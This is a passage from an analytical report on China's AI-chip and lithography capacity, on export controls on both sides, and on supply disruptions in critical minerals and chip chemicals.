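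Epoch AI compares Huawei's output with NVIDIA's by converting both into equivalents of the H100, an NVIDIA chip from 2022. Huawei's 1.5 million processors equal about 880,000 H100s, while the 5.9 million that NVIDIA will produce equal about 23 million. Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much computing power as NVIDIA, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80 percent of China's AI computing power, so the whole country would make about 5 percent as much as NVIDIA alone. Counting chips from Google, Amazon and AMD would widen the gap further.

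NVIDIA's software also gets more out of each chip. But Huawei sells systems that link hundreds or thousands of processors, which partly makes up for the weakness of each one when the work can be divided well among them.

### Wafers or memory

*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) says the supply of SMIC's wafers limits Huawei, while Epoch AI says the limit is HBM. A rough estimate of wafer demand helps show when each could be right. A wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres. If one in five works, a wafer yields about 14 Ascend 950s, so the 1.07 million that Epoch AI expects would take about 6,200 wafers a month. Huawei's phones use similar wafers, and 30 million phone processors a year would take roughly 8,000 more a month at the 70 percent yield in Epoch AI's example.

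That would total about 14,000 wafers a month, which leaves very little for the other designers if Nikkei's figure of under 20,000 is right. If SemiAnalysis's 60,000 is right, SMIC has spare capacity and memory is the main limit.

Epoch AI's argument that memory limits Huawei's output depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) running out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, most of it from CXMT, Huawei's output would stay at around 1 percent of NVIDIA's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, its output would reach only about 11 percent of NVIDIA's in 2028.

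Huawei plans to stack two layers of circuits, a design it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into the same area without finer lithography. But a stack works only if both of its dies work. With the yields in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only 1 or 2 percent of stacks made from the largest dies would. Huawei is starting with phones, and Epoch AI does not expect a stacked version of Ascend, Huawei's AI chip, until 2030, two years after NVIDIA plans to stack finer circuits.

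In September 2026 Huawei said that the Ascend 960 would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). It also admitted that it could not meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

The shortage benefits SMIC. In the second quarter of 2026 it used 93.7 percent of its capacity and told customers to expect "fairer pricing" (James 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Its third-quarter revenue was a record $3.19 billion, 90.8 percent of it from China (Ma 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*). American controls keep Chinese designers of AI chips from using TSMC, so part of SMIC's profit is a quasi-rent created by those controls.

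### Chinese lithography machines

Reports of a Chinese lithography machine can refer to a prototype, a machine that works in a fab, or machines produced in volume. A prototype shows that the main parts can work together. A machine that works in a fab has to print layers on ordinary wafers, day after day, that line up with layers from other machines. Volume production requires a maker to deliver dozens of these machines a year and keep them running. According to ASML, it built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines came in 2019.

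Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes China's prototype EUV machine, which a team of former ASML engineers finished in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but had not made a working chip when the article was published. The team salvaged parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand, and two sources said that the prototype uses restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and rebuild components while a camera films each person's desk.

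The optics are the prototype's weakest part because the team cannot get mirrors from Zeiss. The Changchun Institute of Optics, a state laboratory, found a way to feed the light into the optical system, but the system still needs a lot of work. A team led by Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. At the Harbin Institute of Technology, Zhao Yongpeng developed a source that makes the light with an electric discharge, according to an article reposted by the blog Climateer Investing (2025). Tsinghua University wants to make the light with a particle accelerator, but that would need a ring 100 to 150 metres around and remains an academic project, according to Tom's Hardware.

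China's immersion machines are further along. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, July 2026) identified the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in August 2023. The company has absorbed teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei, and planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that chip plants had the first five and were testing them for 28 nm production. Some critical parts still come from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers have slowed production, according to TrendForce.

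The machines are still on trial, although many headlines reported mass production. Potkin's source says that Aishengna's machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's. ASML plans to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, and if Aishengna made 20 a year, it would need 17 years to replace China's existing machines.

### Why owning a machine is not enough to copy it

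In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one of its EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied it, and nobody has published evidence. In *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, the political scientists Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue that even if China had obtained a machine, it would gain less than many people fear.

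Their main reason is that the parts disturb one another. The laser gives off heat, and the mask stage shakes as it speeds up and slows down, yet the mirrors and sensors nearby must hold their positions to less than the width of an atom. A part that works on a test bench may therefore fail inside the machine. Engineers at ASML and its 5,000 or so suppliers learned to manage these effects over decades of failed tests. Much of what they know is unwritten, and no single engineer knows it all. Taking a finished machine apart doesn't show which problems its design solved.

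ASML's EUV machine also depends on products that other companies developed alongside it. A few firms, mostly Japanese, make the photoresist for EUV light, Tokyo Electron makes essentially all the tools that apply it, and two or three companies make the blank masks. A Chinese copy of the machine would need Chinese versions of these products, matched to one another and to the machine. It would also need engineers to maintain it. ASML has about 10,000 support engineers at its customers' plants, and each trains for nearly a year before working alone.

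China might still try to use a stolen machine that it could not copy. At Patel's figures of 75 wafers an hour and 20 EUV passes for each 3 nm wafer, one machine could expose about 30,000 wafers a year. But SMIC has no 3 nm process, and a machine without ASML's parts and engineers would do far less. China would benefit mostly from what people working on particular components learned from the machine, and Gilli and colleagues accept that this could speed up work on those components.

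The argument is stronger against the idea that China will soon match ASML than against the possibility that China builds a worse machine and uses it anyway. A machine too slow or unreliable for TSMC could still be worth having at SMIC, which already accepts four exposures where TSMC needs one.

Others stress that China can build on existing knowledge, a point Jeff Koch of SemiAnalysis, a former ASML engineer, made to Reuters. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked. For example, ASML tried xenon in its light source before settling on tin, and China can skip that step. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* lists further advantages, including state funding, stolen trade secrets, recruited engineers and AI tools that could speed up design work. Recruitment has helped before. After leaving TSMC and Samsung, Liang Mong Song joined SMIC, and he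 and the engineers he brought with him made it a serious competitor.

AI Futures Project still expects slow progress. It matches each Chinese machine to the most similar ASML machine, then adds the time that later progress took. Yuliangsheng's 2025 immersion prototype resembles ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took another 8 years to sell a machine that could make 7 nm chips, and TSMC took 11 to mass-produce them, so China would reach those milestones in 2033 and 2036. The EUV prototype resembles ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which gives 2037 to 2039. A second method, which counts from the start of China's programmes, gives similar or later dates. But both methods rely on one company's history.

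| Forecaster | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| People close to the EUV project | – | working chips by 2030 (official goal: 2028) |
| Patel | fully Chinese by 2030 | pre-commercial by 2030 |
| UBS, a Swiss bank | high-volume production, 2028–2031 | unlikely within a decade |
| AI Futures Project | commercial use at 7 nm, 2032–2038 | commercial use at 5 nm, 2037–2044 |

UBS's forecasts come from TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The various forecasts conflict less than they seem to because they describe different achievements. ASML's EUV machines were "pre-commercial" from 2006 to 2019, so Patel could be right about 2030 even if China is still a decade away from using its machines in volume. A Chinese machine might print 28 nm chips in volume years before it could achieve the alignment that 7 nm chips need.

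The engineer @lithos_graphein (2026), in *Lithography War*, thinks even 2030 is too early for Chinese immersion machines. He writes that Nikon makes immersion machines as good as ASML's but still cannot get them into advanced plants. That suggests the hardest part is persuading a chipmaker to rebuild its process around a new machine, though the Chinese government can order SMIC to try.

### Whether the controls slowed China or pushed it

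The best evidence that the controls delayed China comes from people involved in its EUV project, who told Reuters that the controls had slowed the country's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. They had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018, the year SMIC ordered an EUV machine that was never delivered. TSMC now makes 2 nm chips, while SMIC is still in the 7 nm class.

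There is also evidence that the controls helped Chinese toolmakers. Chinese chipmakers long avoided local lithography machines, and an executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no manufacturer had dared to switch one on. By September 2025, SMIC was testing one made by Yuliangsheng. YMTC, which makes flash memory, bought about half its equipment from American suppliers before the 2022 controls and is now moving to plants equipped mostly with Chinese tools. Huawei still relies on foreign memory, so the state-run newspaper Global Times goes too far when it argues that the controls created an AI industry that can manage without American technology. But SMIC's profits do help pay for its research.

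China was trying to build its own lithography machines before the export controls. SMEE was founded in 2002 and joined a state programme to build one that year, and China made EUV lithography a national goal in 2015. Huawei's role changed after the controls. It lost access to TSMC in September 2020. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that grew out of Huawei, was founded in 2021, and Yuliangsheng a year later. Without the controls, Huawei would probably have kept buying chips from TSMC and left lithography to SMEE, which had made little progress in twenty years.

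The controls were also a poor test of what a real cut-off would do. Chinese firms could still import many advanced immersion machines because the rules barred sales only to particular companies, as the House Select Committee on the CCP found in 2025. According to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, SMIC made its 7 nm chips on ASML machines it had stockpiled. The imports reduced both the delay the controls caused and the incentive to use Chinese machines.

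Export controls can delay China's chipmaking and also speed up its replacement of foreign tools with domestic ones. Comparing controlled tools with uncontrolled ones can help estimate how much the controls sped up that replacement. If, for example, Chinese suppliers' share of the home market rose from 10 to 40 percent for controlled tools and from 10 to 20 percent for the rest, the controls could explain at most about 20 points of the 30-point rise. They might explain less, because Beijing also gives more money to tools it expects to lose access to.

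The controls mostly exclude the machines that join stacked dies, so these machines can be compared with restricted tools. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch maker, rose from 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI. Chinese firms kept buying foreign machines where they could, even as the Chinese toolmaker Naura released its own version in March 2026. Chinese suppliers have gained ground in etching tools, which the controls do cover. This contrast fits the view that controls speed up substitution, but one type of tool in a fast-growing market is weak evidence.

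SMIC's orders after its trials will be the most useful evidence on lithography. If it orders more of Aishengna's machines while it can still buy ASML's, either the machines are good enough or the government is insisting. If it orders more only after a ban, the ban is more likely the reason. Huawei's output in 2027 will be better evidence of how much the restrictions are delaying China, because by then Huawei should have used up its stockpile of foreign memory.

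## China's export controls on gallium, germanium and rare earths

Chipmakers outside China need metals that come mostly from China, which itself needs foreign machines to make its best chips. The Chinese government has required licences to export gallium and germanium since 2023. In April 2025 it added seven of the *rare earths*, a family of 17 metals with similar chemistry. It has tightened these controls several times in response to American limits on chips and chipmaking tools. The amounts are small; according to Akimitsu, the world produced 909 tonnes of new gallium in 2025, which would fill between two and three shipping containers.

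### What the metals do

AI processors contain almost no gallium, but the equipment around them uses it. Makers of data-centre power supplies increasingly use gallium nitride because it switches high voltages with less waste heat than silicon. Gallium arsenide is used in the radio chips in phones and in some of the lasers that carry data between servers.

Germanium goes into the processor itself. Chipmakers grow silicon mixed with germanium at the ends of some transistors. Germanium atoms are slightly larger than silicon atoms, so the mixture squeezes the silicon between the ends, which lets current flow more easily. At 2 nm, chipmakers also stack silicon and silicon-germanium in alternating layers, then etch the silicon-germanium away to leave thin silicon sheets that the transistor's gate can surround.

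Very little germanium ends up on a wafer. A wafer with three silicon-germanium layers, each 10 nanometres thick and a quarter germanium, holds less than 3 milligrams of the metal, so a million such wafers hold about 3 kilograms. Even if the process wasted 99 percent of the germanium gas, a million wafers would need only about 300 kilograms of germanium, worth $1.5 million at $5,000 a kilogram. A foundry can easily afford to store several years' supply.

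Chipmaking uses rare earths mostly in its machines. Neodymium magnets drive the motors that move the wafer in a lithography machine, and magnet makers add dysprosium or terbium to keep magnets strong when hot. Yttrium oxide coats the inside of etching chambers because it resists the fluorine plasma that etches silicon. Since April 2025, China has controlled exports of several rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium but not neodymium on its own, according to S&P Global. Chamber coatings wear out, while a magnet lasts about as long as its machine, so a yttrium shortage would affect working factories first and a magnet shortage would delay new machines.

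### How refineries recover gallium

Gallium has no ore of its own but occurs in traces, around 50 grams a tonne, in bauxite, the ore of aluminium. An alumina refinery crushes the bauxite and treats it with hot caustic soda under pressure. This dissolves the aluminium and most of the gallium, because the two metals are chemically alike. The refinery filters out the residue, cools the liquid until aluminium hydroxide crystallises, and reuses the liquid to dissolve more bauxite. Much of the gallium stays in the liquid and builds up over many cycles.

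To recover the gallium, the refinery pumps some of the liquid through a column of resin beads that bind the metal, washes it off the beads and plates it out with an electric current. The recovered gallium is about 99.99 percent pure. Makers of gallium chips need at least 99.9999 percent, so specialist firms, several of them outside China, purify it further. China's 99 percent share is of the low-purity metal.

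An alumina refinery has little to gain from recovering gallium. For example, a refinery that turns 5 million tonnes of bauxite a year into 2 million tonnes of alumina would get 100 tonnes of gallium if it recovered 40 percent of the 250 tonnes in the bauxite. At $300 a kilogram the gallium would be worth $30 million, while the alumina, at $400 a tonne, would be worth $800 million. Selling that much gallium, 11 percent of world output, might also push down its price.

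Chinese refiners installed the equipment anyway, with state encouragement. Akimitsu's concentration index for gallium rose from 9,401 in 2020 to 9,804 in 2025, which implies that China's share rose from about 97 to 99 percent. Russia and Japan produce the rest. Western refineries handle about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it.

### Whether the concentration was built

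Akimitsu's conclusion that people built this concentration rests mainly on a comparison of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index at three stages:

| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

Reserves are the part of a mineral that companies could extract profitably at current prices with current methods. This biases the comparison, because cheap Chinese supply gives other countries little reason to look for ore or prove that they have it. But more exploration would probably strengthen Akimitsu's conclusion by showing that the ore is even more widely spread.

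Gallium is the best example for the argument, though it does not appear in the table because the US Geological Survey reports no reserves for it. China refines roughly 60 percent of the world's alumina, so if every refinery recovered the same share of its gallium, China would make roughly 60 percent of the metal. It makes 99 percent because refiners elsewhere closed their recovery equipment or never installed it. China's share of alumina refining also owes little to geology, since the country imports most of its bauxite.

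The argument is weaker for rare earths. China holds 52 percent of the reserves, ahead of Brazil with 25 and Australia with 7, but these shares don't reflect the large differences between the metals. Most rare-earth ore consists of cerium and lanthanum, which are cheap and plentiful. Dysprosium and terbium come largely from clays in southern China and Myanmar, so an index for those two alone would start higher. Brazil and Australia have deposits that contain them, so a country outside China can still build a supply, but from fewer deposits.

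Akimitsu also cites a 2016 estimate that existing bauxite and zinc streams could yield five times the gallium produced at the time. World production has more than doubled since, so these streams could probably yield two to three times current production. A large part of that potential is in Chinese refineries.

### Why rivals closed

Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all made gallium until cheaper Chinese metal drove them out. Each closure made commercial sense for the company concerned.

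In 2010 China cut its export quotas for rare earths, and shipments to Japan stopped during a dispute over islands. Prices rose many times over, and investors put money into Molycorp, which reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California. Then prices collapsed, and Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015. Lynas of Australia survived partly because Japanese backers had lent it $250 million and later eased the terms.

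Price is only part of the difficulty, because rare earths are hard to separate. Their chemistry is so similar that a plant has to shake the dissolved metals with an organic solvent again and again. Each time, the solvent takes up slightly more of one metal than of its neighbour. If a step raises the ratio between two metals by a factor of 1.5, then going from an equal mixture to 1,000 parts to one takes

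ln(1,000) ÷ ln(1.5) ≈ 17

steps, and reaching 100,000 to one takes 29. The plant needs more steps to recover what each pass leaves behind, and it repeats the process for each metal it wants, so a full plant has hundreds of tanks. They also affect one another, and a wrong setting in one can take weeks to show up in the product. Chinese firms have spent decades learning to run such plants. In December 2023 China banned the export of its extraction and separation technology, so a newcomer cannot simply buy it.

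Gallium, by contrast, needs only a recovery line at a working refinery. Akimitsu lists projects announced since 2023 in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States. Metlen, a Greek aluminium producer, said in January 2025 that it would make 50 tonnes a year by 2028. Alcoa planned a line making 100 tonnes a year at its refinery in Western Australia, with backing from the American, Australian and Japanese governments, and hoped to start it in 2026. Together, the two projects would add 150 tonnes a year to the roughly 9 tonnes now made outside China. The United States uses only about 20 tonnes of gallium metal a year, though it also imports gallium in finished wafers and chips.

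Rare-earth projects take longer and need more protection. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, which now owns Mountain Pass. It guaranteed the company $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years, when the market price was nearer $60. Akimitsu recommends this kind of price floor, which protects MP from the kind of price collapse that ruined Molycorp. MP's large new magnet plant is due to start in 2028. Akimitsu doubts that anyone can rebuild rare-earth processing quickly and recommends stockpiles in the meantime.

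Buyers can also use smaller amounts of rare earths. Akimitsu cites an American government estimate that doubling the price would cut the amount of heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium, in certain magnets by about 43 percent. Dropping rare earths altogether is much harder, because a magnet without them is about a tenth as strong.

### From licences to a truce

Four sets of Chinese controls were on the books in early December 2026, two of them partly or wholly on hold:

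| In force from | Control | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences to export gallium and germanium to any country | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Licences to export seven rare earths, and magnets containing them | In force |
| October 2025 (announced) | Licences for five more rare earths and for some goods made abroad | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

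Each step closely followed an American one. China announced the December 2024 ban the day after the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory. It introduced the rare-earth licences of April 2025 two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. It announced its widest controls yet on 9 October 2025, ten days after Washington extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of companies already on it.

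The October rules, which borrowed from American law, would have required a Chinese licence for certain products made outside China if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. Officials would also have reviewed case by case licence applications for rare earths used to make processors at 14 nm and below, which include every leading AI chip.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. China suspended the October rules and the ban on sales to the United States for about a year, while the United States suspended its subsidiary rule and cut a tariff. China kept its licensing requirements from 2023 and April 2025, as well as the part of the 2024 notice that forbids sales to the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*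 (2026).

In November 2026 China extended the suspensions by two months instead of another year. Its Commerce Ministry applied the same two-month extension to 16 American firms that it had barred in April 2025 from buying *dual-use* goods (those with both civilian and military uses). The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) notes that the new end date for the gallium and germanium suspension roughly matches the end of the tariff truce on 10 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a research organisation, told VOA (2026) that China had paused its restrictions on the United States without dismantling its licensing system.

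Short extensions suit China's government because it can let a suspension lapse without announcing anything new. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University calls this a "re-escalation switch" in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). China did not use it in November, although the United States had just restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had expected chips rented abroad to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027.

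### Prices, detours and delays

Export licensing made some materials much more expensive outside China than inside it. According to the price agency Argus, yttrium oxide cost about $270 a kilogram in Europe by November 2025, roughly 45 times its price in January, while in China it still cost about $7. Germanium in Europe rose from just over $1,000 a kilogram at the start of 2023 to nearly $5,000 in September 2025, according to Fastmarkets, another price agency.

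A tonne of yttrium oxide that cost $7,000 in China could sell for $270,000 in Europe, which gave traders a strong incentive to evade the export controls. Traders also got around China's ban on exports to the United States. Reuters found that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, about as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, so most of it probably came from China. The ban covered shipments through third countries from the start, but enforcing it abroad is difficult. In June 2026 China issued a notice inviting people to report firms that evade mineral licensing, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control*.

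Export volumes fell sharply after each new licence rule and then partly recovered. Chinese customs recorded no exports of gallium or germanium metal in August 2023, the first month of licensing. Exports of rare-earth magnets were about three quarters lower in May 2025 than a year earlier. Slow approvals caused part of the fall. In a survey by the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, 40 percent of respondents said approval took longer than the official 45 days, and 40 percent said the process had added more than two months to deliveries, according to Porylo's *China Export Controls Concerning*.

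The controls also burden Chinese exporters. Reuters counted 135 public questions about export rules on the Commerce Ministry's website in 2025, compared with 43 in the previous six years, according to The Business Times' *As Trump reins in China tech curbs*. Makers of pill boxes and printed billboards asked whether a small magnet made their products subject to the controls, and the ministry gave vague answers.

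The shortage hurt carmakers most. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May 2025 because it lacked magnets. No large chipmaker is known to have stopped a line because it lacked gallium, germanium or rare earths, probably because chipmakers need so little of them and can pay almost any price. Smaller suppliers have less protection. VIGO Photonics, a Polish infrared detector maker that China listed in July 2026, used to buy indium phosphide wafers from China. According to CeSI's *EU-China*, about half the revenue of its semiconductor materials business depended on them. That business brought in 8.8 percent of the company's revenue, so about 4 percent of the total was at risk.

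### Sindlhauser

Sindlhauser Materials, listed on the same day as VIGO, was in much greater danger. The firm, founded in 1995 in Kempten, Bavaria, sells metals, ceramics and rare earths that customers vaporise in a vacuum to lay thin films on lenses, sensors and chips. The Russian news site CNews cites one count of 11 employees and a maximum of 50 on the firm's LinkedIn page. Sindlhauser is part of ASML's supply chain, but nobody has said publicly what it supplies, according to Xataka's *Un proveedor crítico de ASML puede quedarse sin materias primas chinas*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much its closure would hurt ASML.

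The dispute began with the war in Ukraine. On 23 July 2026 the EU adopted its 21st round of sanctions against Russia and restricted exports to 14 companies in mainland China and Hong Kong. The next day China's Commerce Ministry, citing the sanctions, put 14 European organisations on its export control list, according to Kayhan's *China Adds 14 European Entities to Export Control List*. Most of the better-known organisations, such as the German arms maker Rheinmetall, had an obvious link to defence.

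Being on the control list is much worse for a buyer than waiting for a slow licence. The notice, in 新华网's *商务部公告2026年第30号 公布将14家欧盟实体列入出口管制管控名单* (2026), bars Chinese exporters from selling any dual-use goods to the 14 listed EU entities. It also bars people and firms abroad from passing Chinese dual-use goods on to them, and orders current deliveries to stop at once. Exporters can apply for an exception in special cases. Even if Sindlhauser had offered 40 times the Chinese price for yttrium, a dealer in Japan with Chinese yttrium in stock could not have sold it any without breaking Chinese law and risking its own supply.

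Sindlhauser bought nearly all its rare earths from China and had done little to find other sources, even though licensing had begun more than a year earlier. It might have been able to afford a reserve. If it used 100 kilograms of yttrium oxide a year, an invented figure, a year's stock would have cost $27,000 at the European price of late 2025 and $700 at the Chinese price. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in October that the firm could close within months, according to a summary by the Chinese news site Guancha. The German and Bavarian governments helped it look for other suppliers, recycle material and find money.

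European officials were also troubled that China had found such a small company at all. To get a licence, a foreign buyer has to say who its customers are and how and where it will use the material, and to send photographs of the final product. After a year and a half of these applications, Chinese officials know a great deal about European supply chains. The German government receives no comparable information, and it did not know that companies had been sending China their trade secrets. Licensing lets China monitor a trade as well as stop it, as control of a network hub does in Farrell and Newman's account.

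The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, discussed a sanctions swap in Beijing on 8 and 9 October. The EU and China also agreed to warn each other of new export restrictions. The EU was expected to move first, which required the consent of all its member states, according to Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier*. On 26 November, the EU removed Yusha Group, a Hubei textile company it had listed in February 2025, from its sanctions list. 聯合新聞網 cites an earlier South China Morning Post report that the two sides had discussed trading Yusha's removal for Sindlhauser's.

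China welcomed the decision the same day and asked for more removals. It said it was reviewing applications from unnamed "relevant EU enterprises" to leave its own list, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes EU's removal of Chinese firm from sanctions list* (2026). By early December it had announced no decision, so Sindlhauser was still on China's list although the EU had carried out its side of the exchange.

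Even if China removes Sindlhauser from its list, the exchange has drawbacks for the EU. Other companies will ask for the same treatment, and China has learned that it can weaken sanctions over a war by listing a firm with a few dozen employees. Some officials also worry that European firms will feel less urgency to find suppliers outside China once the threat has passed.

### What the controls won, and what they cost China

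China's controls forced the United States to back down in 2025. In May, Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China, and in early July it lifted the restriction after China agreed to speed up rare-earth exports. Later in July it allowed NVIDIA to resume selling the H20 to China, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said was part of the deal on magnets. Washington suspended the subsidiary rule after Busan in a similar exchange.

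All three concessions undid measures the United States had introduced the same year. The older controls on chipmaking tools and the Dutch ban on EUV machines stayed in place. The December 2025 permission to sell H200 chips to China went further, but minerals may have had little to do with it. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, says that Trump "believes in tech exports to China", and NVIDIA had lobbied hard. In November 2026 Washington tightened its rules again despite the threat to minerals. China's leverage seems to work better for stopping or reversing new American measures than for removing established ones.

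Each use of the controls also gives buyers a reason to look elsewhere. A third of the affected European firms are shifting their sourcing, according to Caixin Global's *Beijing's rare earth controls risk undermining China as a reliable supplier* (2026). In *MOFCOM's New Rules*, ChinaTalk interprets China's October 2026 proposals to restrict exports of tunnel-boring machines, solar manufacturing equipment and drones as a search for new leverage while other countries work to escape the threat of rare-earth controls.

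China can also slow companies that are trying to replace its supply. On 22 June 2026 it put two of the main American ones, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, on its export control list (深圳新闻网, *商务部公告2026年第23号 公布将10家美国实体列入出口管制管控名单决定*, 2026). China said it did so because Washington had added firms to its own list of Chinese military companies (*China äußert sich zur Aufnahme von zehn US-Unternehmen in die Exportkontrollliste*, 2026). Neither company can now buy Chinese dual-use goods, which may include materials and equipment it needs to get started.

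Japan's experience after 2010 suggests that buyers reduce their dependence on China slowly. Japan invested in Lynas, recycled more and redesigned magnets, but more than a decade later it still bought about 60 percent of its rare earths from China, down from about 90. The truce may slow diversification further, because an investor in a yttrium plant cannot know whether the European price in a few years will be nearer $270 or $7, and each two-month extension prolongs that uncertainty. A government price guarantee like MP's solves this problem, but taxpayers pay the difference whenever cheap Chinese metal pushes the market price below the guaranteed one.

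How long China can threaten supply depends on the metal. Alcoa's line alone would make five times as much gallium metal as the United States uses in a year, so a ban on sales to American buyers could lose much of its effect soon after the line starts up. Producing dysprosium and terbium takes ore, a separation plant and people who can run it, so China will probably be able to threaten their supply into the 2030s.

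## Interrupted supplies of chip chemicals and gases since 2019

Chip plants outside China have coped with Beijing's mineral controls partly because they use little of the metals. They use chemicals and gases much faster and cannot store all of them for long. Three interruptions since 2019 have tested how quickly other suppliers could replace the lost supply. Japan began requiring licenses to export chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Ukraine's neon plants closed in 2022, and the war with Iran cut off Qatar's helium in 2026.

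### Japan and South Korea

In late 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Nippon Steel and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to compensate Koreans forced to work for them under Japanese colonial rule. Japan held that a 1965 treaty had settled such claims. On 1 July 2019 it announced that exporters would need a separate licence for each shipment of three chemicals to South Korea. One licence had previously covered many shipments. Japanese officials cited lapses in South Korea's export controls, but Shinzo Abe, then prime minister, later wrote that the dispute over the court rulings had led to the decision, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Resumed Semiconductor Material Exports, but Korea's Market Share Recovery Remains Difficult*.

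Chipmakers need hydrogen fluoride, which dissolves silicon dioxide, to clean and etch wafers, and they need photoresist for every round of lithography. The third chemical, fluorinated polyimide, goes mostly into flexible screens. In the table, Japan's share of world output comes from *Japan to lift restrictions on export of 3 chip components to Korea* (2023), by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its share of South Korean imports before the controls comes from Kim (2024), in *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions*, and its share in 2022 comes from Asia Business Daily's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*.

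| Chemical | World output, 2019 | Korean imports, January 2018 to June 2019 | Korean imports, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 90% | 94% | 77% |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 70% | 43% | 8% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 90% | 45% | 33% |

The polyimide figures are the least reliable. Under a different customs code, ETNews puts Japan's share of Korean imports at 94 percent in 2020.

Japan expected to take about three months to review a licence, while South Korean chipmakers usually kept one or two months of stock, according to a Nikkei report carried by SGGP. A source at SK Hynix said the company would have to halt production if it could not get the materials for that long. Production did not halt, and chipmakers coped with each chemical in a different way.

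South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by more than 80 percent in the first month of Japan's export controls. Kim attributes the drop to Korean firms switching suppliers, on the grounds that Japan never enforced a ban. But Morita Chemical, which sold over 90 percent of its exports to South Korea, got no licence for six months, and Japan approved no exports of the liquid form until November. Much of the early drop therefore probably came from Japan withholding supply.

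Korean plants bought hydrogen fluoride from Taiwan at first, then from local firms. Soulbrain completed a plant for very pure liquid hydrogen fluoride early in 2020, and SK Materials began mass-producing the gas in the middle of that year. Soulbrain was quick partly because its plant was already under construction in August 2019, according to the Taipei Times (2019). Imports from Japan fell from 19,835 tonnes in 2019 to 4,942 in 2020, and to 3,451 in 2022. However, Japanese firms still dominate the dry form that the most advanced processes need, according to SemiMedia's *South Korea pushes semiconductor material self-sufficiency, but key gaps remain* (2025).

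Photoresist imports from Japan, by contrast, nearly doubled in July 2019 as chipmakers built up stocks. They fell by two thirds two months later and were back to normal after a year. Kim explains the difference with a model in which the risk of a refusal encourages firms to stockpile, while the extra paperwork encourages them to buy elsewhere. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on what share of its supply a firm bought from Japan to begin with. If Japan supplies 94 percent of an input, the other suppliers would have to sell almost 17 times as much to replace it (100 ÷ 6), compared with 1.75 times as much if Japan supplies 43 percent.

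Samsung also bought six to ten months' worth of photoresist from a Belgian supplier owned by Japan's JSR. In *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, Makioka and Zhang (2024) estimate that the controls raised the value of South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium roughly tenfold. They count this as a successful substitution, but Kim sees it as a way around the licensing rule. Kim's reading is more persuasive because Samsung still depended on a Japanese company's recipe.

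The controls on photoresist were also narrow. They mainly covered photoresist for EUV lithography, which made up less than 1 percent of the customs category by weight. Japan eased the controls in December 2019. The South Korean firm Dongjin Semichem started mass-producing photoresist at the end of 2022, but three Japanese firms still had 97 percent of the market for EUV photoresist in 2025.

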